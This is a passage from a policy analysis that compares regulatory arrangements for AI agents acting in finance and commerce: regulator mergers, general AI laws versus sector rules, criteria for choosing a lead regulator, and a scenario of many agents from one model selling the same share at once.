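A compulsory body would also have to withstand legal challenges. *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents the abstract of a paper on this question by the law professor Kevin Frazier. Courts have generally let private bodies help regulate an industry if a public agency keeps the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that could ban a model without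 government review would probably fail this test.

### Whether merging regulators helps

A new agency could also replace some of the old ones. Freeman and Rossi agree that mergers sometimes make sense, but give three reasons not to expect much from them.

The first is political, because committees, officials and industries get used to the present division and defend it. In 2008 the Treasury proposed merging the SEC and the CFTC, but Congress kept both when it rewrote financial law in 2010. Congress also left food safety divided among more than 15 agencies, which had 71 agreements with each other on the subject.

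The second obstacle is legal, because a President cannot carry out a large merger of agencies alone. President Nixon created the EPA in 1970 by reorganizing existing offices, but Congress still defined its powers. Even after *Slaughter*, a President cannot move an agency's statutory duties to another agency.

Finally, merging agencies may move a dispute without settling it. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security from parts of the more than 40 agencies that had worked on the issue. Agencies still disputed who handled drug trafficking, and the GAO warned that these disputes could endanger officers.

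Merging regulators can also hide useful disagreement. If a bank supervisor and a competition authority disagreed about the large US banks' ban on outside agents, they might argue in public, each with its own experts. In a merged agency, one head could settle the matter privately. Customers would also lose a second regulator that might catch problems the first missed.

From 1997 the UK combined about ten financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), a merger it later partly undid. The FSA supervised both the soundness of banks and their treatment of customers. In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The FSA's own review found that its supervisors had not engaged enough with the bank and that their managers had not properly checked their work.

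After the merger, the FSA still had to coordinate with the Treasury and the Bank of England under an MOU. When a member of Parliament asked Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, who was in charge, King asked what the member meant by "in charge".

In April 2013 the UK replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA) with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct. The government argued that the FSA's remit had been too broad for it to focus on both. The new law requires the two regulators to coordinate, and lets the PRA block FCA actions that could threaten financial stability.

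This is weak evidence against merged regulators in general, because the United States had many separate regulators and suffered the same crisis. The tie-break rule is a better lesson for overseeing AI agents. Parliament decided in advance which regulator's view would prevail in one kind of conflict. Neither the UK's digital forum nor the 2026 agreement between the SEC and the CFTC has such a rule.

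Smaller mergers are more practical. In March 2025 the UK government announced that it would fold the Payment Systems Regulator into the FCA, which already shared staff with it. For the example agent, merging the SEC and the CFTC would put shares and event contracts under one regulator, but it would not change oversight of the banks, the shopping or the developer.

### General AI laws and sector rules

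The study by Schwab and colleagues is also the best evidence on whether a general AI law works better than rules for each sector. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which is home to a developer of the most advanced models. The researchers read 101 laws, guidelines, bills and strategies that dealt with general-purpose AI up to July 30, 2026. They recorded each provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of the 382 provisions were in binding law, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions.

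| Jurisdiction | Main approach | Binding provisions | Notable weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | General AI law | 26 | No binding duty to report near misses |
| **South Korea** | General AI law | 8 | The law has no channel for reporting serious incidents |
| **UK** | Sector laws and guidance | 12 | No binding duty on developers of general-purpose models |
| **Japan** | Guidance | 0 | Depends on firms choosing to comply |

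An advantage of sector rules is that the regulator already has a relationship with the firms. None of the five financial-sector documents in the study was a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions came from bodies that could enforce them. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. Firms may also comply without a formal threat. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

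But sector rules seldom apply to developers. Only four of the 97 provisions in sector documents dealt with testing the model itself, and none of the four was enforceable. Sector rules also keep their old triggers for reporting, such as data breaches, service failures and suspicious transactions. If the example agent sells the wrong shares through a valid order, none of these has occurred, so the firm may have nothing to report.

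General laws do better at regulating developers, though they also leave gaps. South Korea imposes binding duties on the developers of very large models, but its only provision for reporting serious AI incidents is in voluntary guidance for financial companies. General laws can also differ in which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions.

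The study has limits as a guide to agents. It counts the requirements in documents but doesn't measure how well they are enforced, and it leaves out the United States and China. Its definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, major disruption and serious damage to property, so many consumer losses would not qualify. It still supports combining a general law for developers with sector rules for the firms that use agents.

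### Applying the criteria to the example agent

Seven criteria matter in choosing a lead:

- **Expertise:** whether the staff understand the agent and the markets it acts in.
- **Access:** whether the regulator can obtain the agent's logs and test its model.
- **Power to sanction:** whether it can stop and punish a firm.
- **Reach over developers:** whether that power covers the company behind the model.
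- **Risk of capture:** how easily the regulator could come to serve the industry it oversees.
- **Cost:** what the arrangement adds to present spending, and who pays.
- **Speed of legal change:** how soon the arrangement could start.

| | Sector regulators | FTC leads | Model body plus sector regulators | New AI agency | Supervised industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise** | Know each market, but not how the steps connect | Knows deception, but not trading | Model testers work with market experts | Has to hire both | Knows models better than customers |
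| **Access** | Inspect brokers' and banks' records | Can demand logs when it investigates | Model tests and firms' records, if they share | Depends on the statute | Members' models; few deployers' logs |
| **Power to sanction** | Can halt trades and transfers through licensed firms | Can sue the deployer, but not banks | Keeps sector powers and adds orders to developers | Depends on the statute | Can expel members, if membership is compulsory |
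| **Reach over developers** | Little | Deception and unfair practices | Direct, but perhaps only for catastrophic risks | Direct, if Congress agrees | Members only |
| **Risk of capture** | Industry has to win over several agencies | One agency to lobby | Model body deals with very few companies | One agency to lobby, with one industry | High, since developers pay |
| **Cost** | Lowest | A registry and more staff | A testing laboratory | Highest | Paid by industry |
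| **Speed** | Can start now | Can start now; the registry needs a statute | Needs a statute | Needs a long statute | Fast if voluntary; otherwise needs a statute |

Some of these criteria should count more than others. The first test should be whether a regulator can quickly stop the firm causing the harm, because a memorandum of understanding lets the lead use other regulators' expertise and records but not their powers. The risk of regulatory capture also deserves extra weight, because other agencies can do little if the lead does not want to act.

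Several arrangements would take too long to be options for now. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, 2026. States may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a study commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the study's recommendations from January. Those powers, like the FRONTIER Act, concern catastrophes more than bad trades.

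For the example agent, the SEC should lead under present law. The customer is likely to have more money in shares than in event contracts or a washing machine, and the SEC can act quickly through FINRA. The FTC should oversee the shopping and whatever the deployer tells customers about the product. The CFTC and the bank regulators would continue to oversee their own parts of the agent's activity.

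The SEC is far from ideal because its authority over the deployer is uncertain except in cases of fraud, and it has been bringing fewer cases. The arrangement therefore needs a backstop independent of the SEC, such as a group of state attorneys general with its own budget. Congress could later add a body for AI models that is required to answer the SEC's questions about a developer's tests. This would be a smaller change than creating a new agency and would fill the most important gap in the sector regulators' column.

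### How other facts change the answer

If the agent trades only shares, the SEC and FINRA already cover nearly everything it does, and the other agencies need only somewhere to forward complaints. If it trades only event contracts, the CFTC and the NFA take their place, although states may still object to contracts on sports. The choice of lead regulator is clearest when the broker builds the agent into its own app, because FINRA can then inspect the deployer. Whether the agent trades shares or event contracts, a new agency would add little besides access to the developer.

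The FTC is the natural lead for a shopping agent that pays by card. The SEC has no role, and the bank regulators matter only if the payment goes wrong. Warner's bill suits this agent because a registry would tell the FTC who the deployer is before any harm occurs. The UK has less need of such a bill because, since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offense.

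When a swarm of agents from many firms causes harm, each firm may look blameless. Suppose 40 deployers use the same model and each has 2,500 customers. After an update, all 100,000 agents rate the same share as the weakest holding, and each sells $2,000 of it within ten minutes. The sales total $200 million, and the price collapses. Each deployer sees only $5 million of sales, all within its customers' instructions, so none has to send the incident notice described in the draft MOU.

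Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction prepared for this. Every reporting duty in their sample has one organization report on matters within its own control, and none requires anyone to combine reports from different developers. In the United States, the SEC could use its database of orders to identify the brokers behind the sales, but not the model they had in common. The developer might know which deployers used the model but not what their customers owned.

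The SEC should still lead the immediate response, because it oversees the exchanges that can pause trading. Bank regulators should lead if the swarm were draining deposits, and competition authorities if it were raising prices. But none of them could explain the cause without the developer's help, so the case for a separate body to oversee models is much stronger for a swarm than for a single agent.

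Someone would also have to combine the reports. The Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which gathers data for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, can subpoena financial companies, but not the developer of a general-purpose model. Congress could extend the power to developers whose models trade or move money for customers, and require deployers to report which version of a model they use. The office could then warn whichever regulator could stop the harm.
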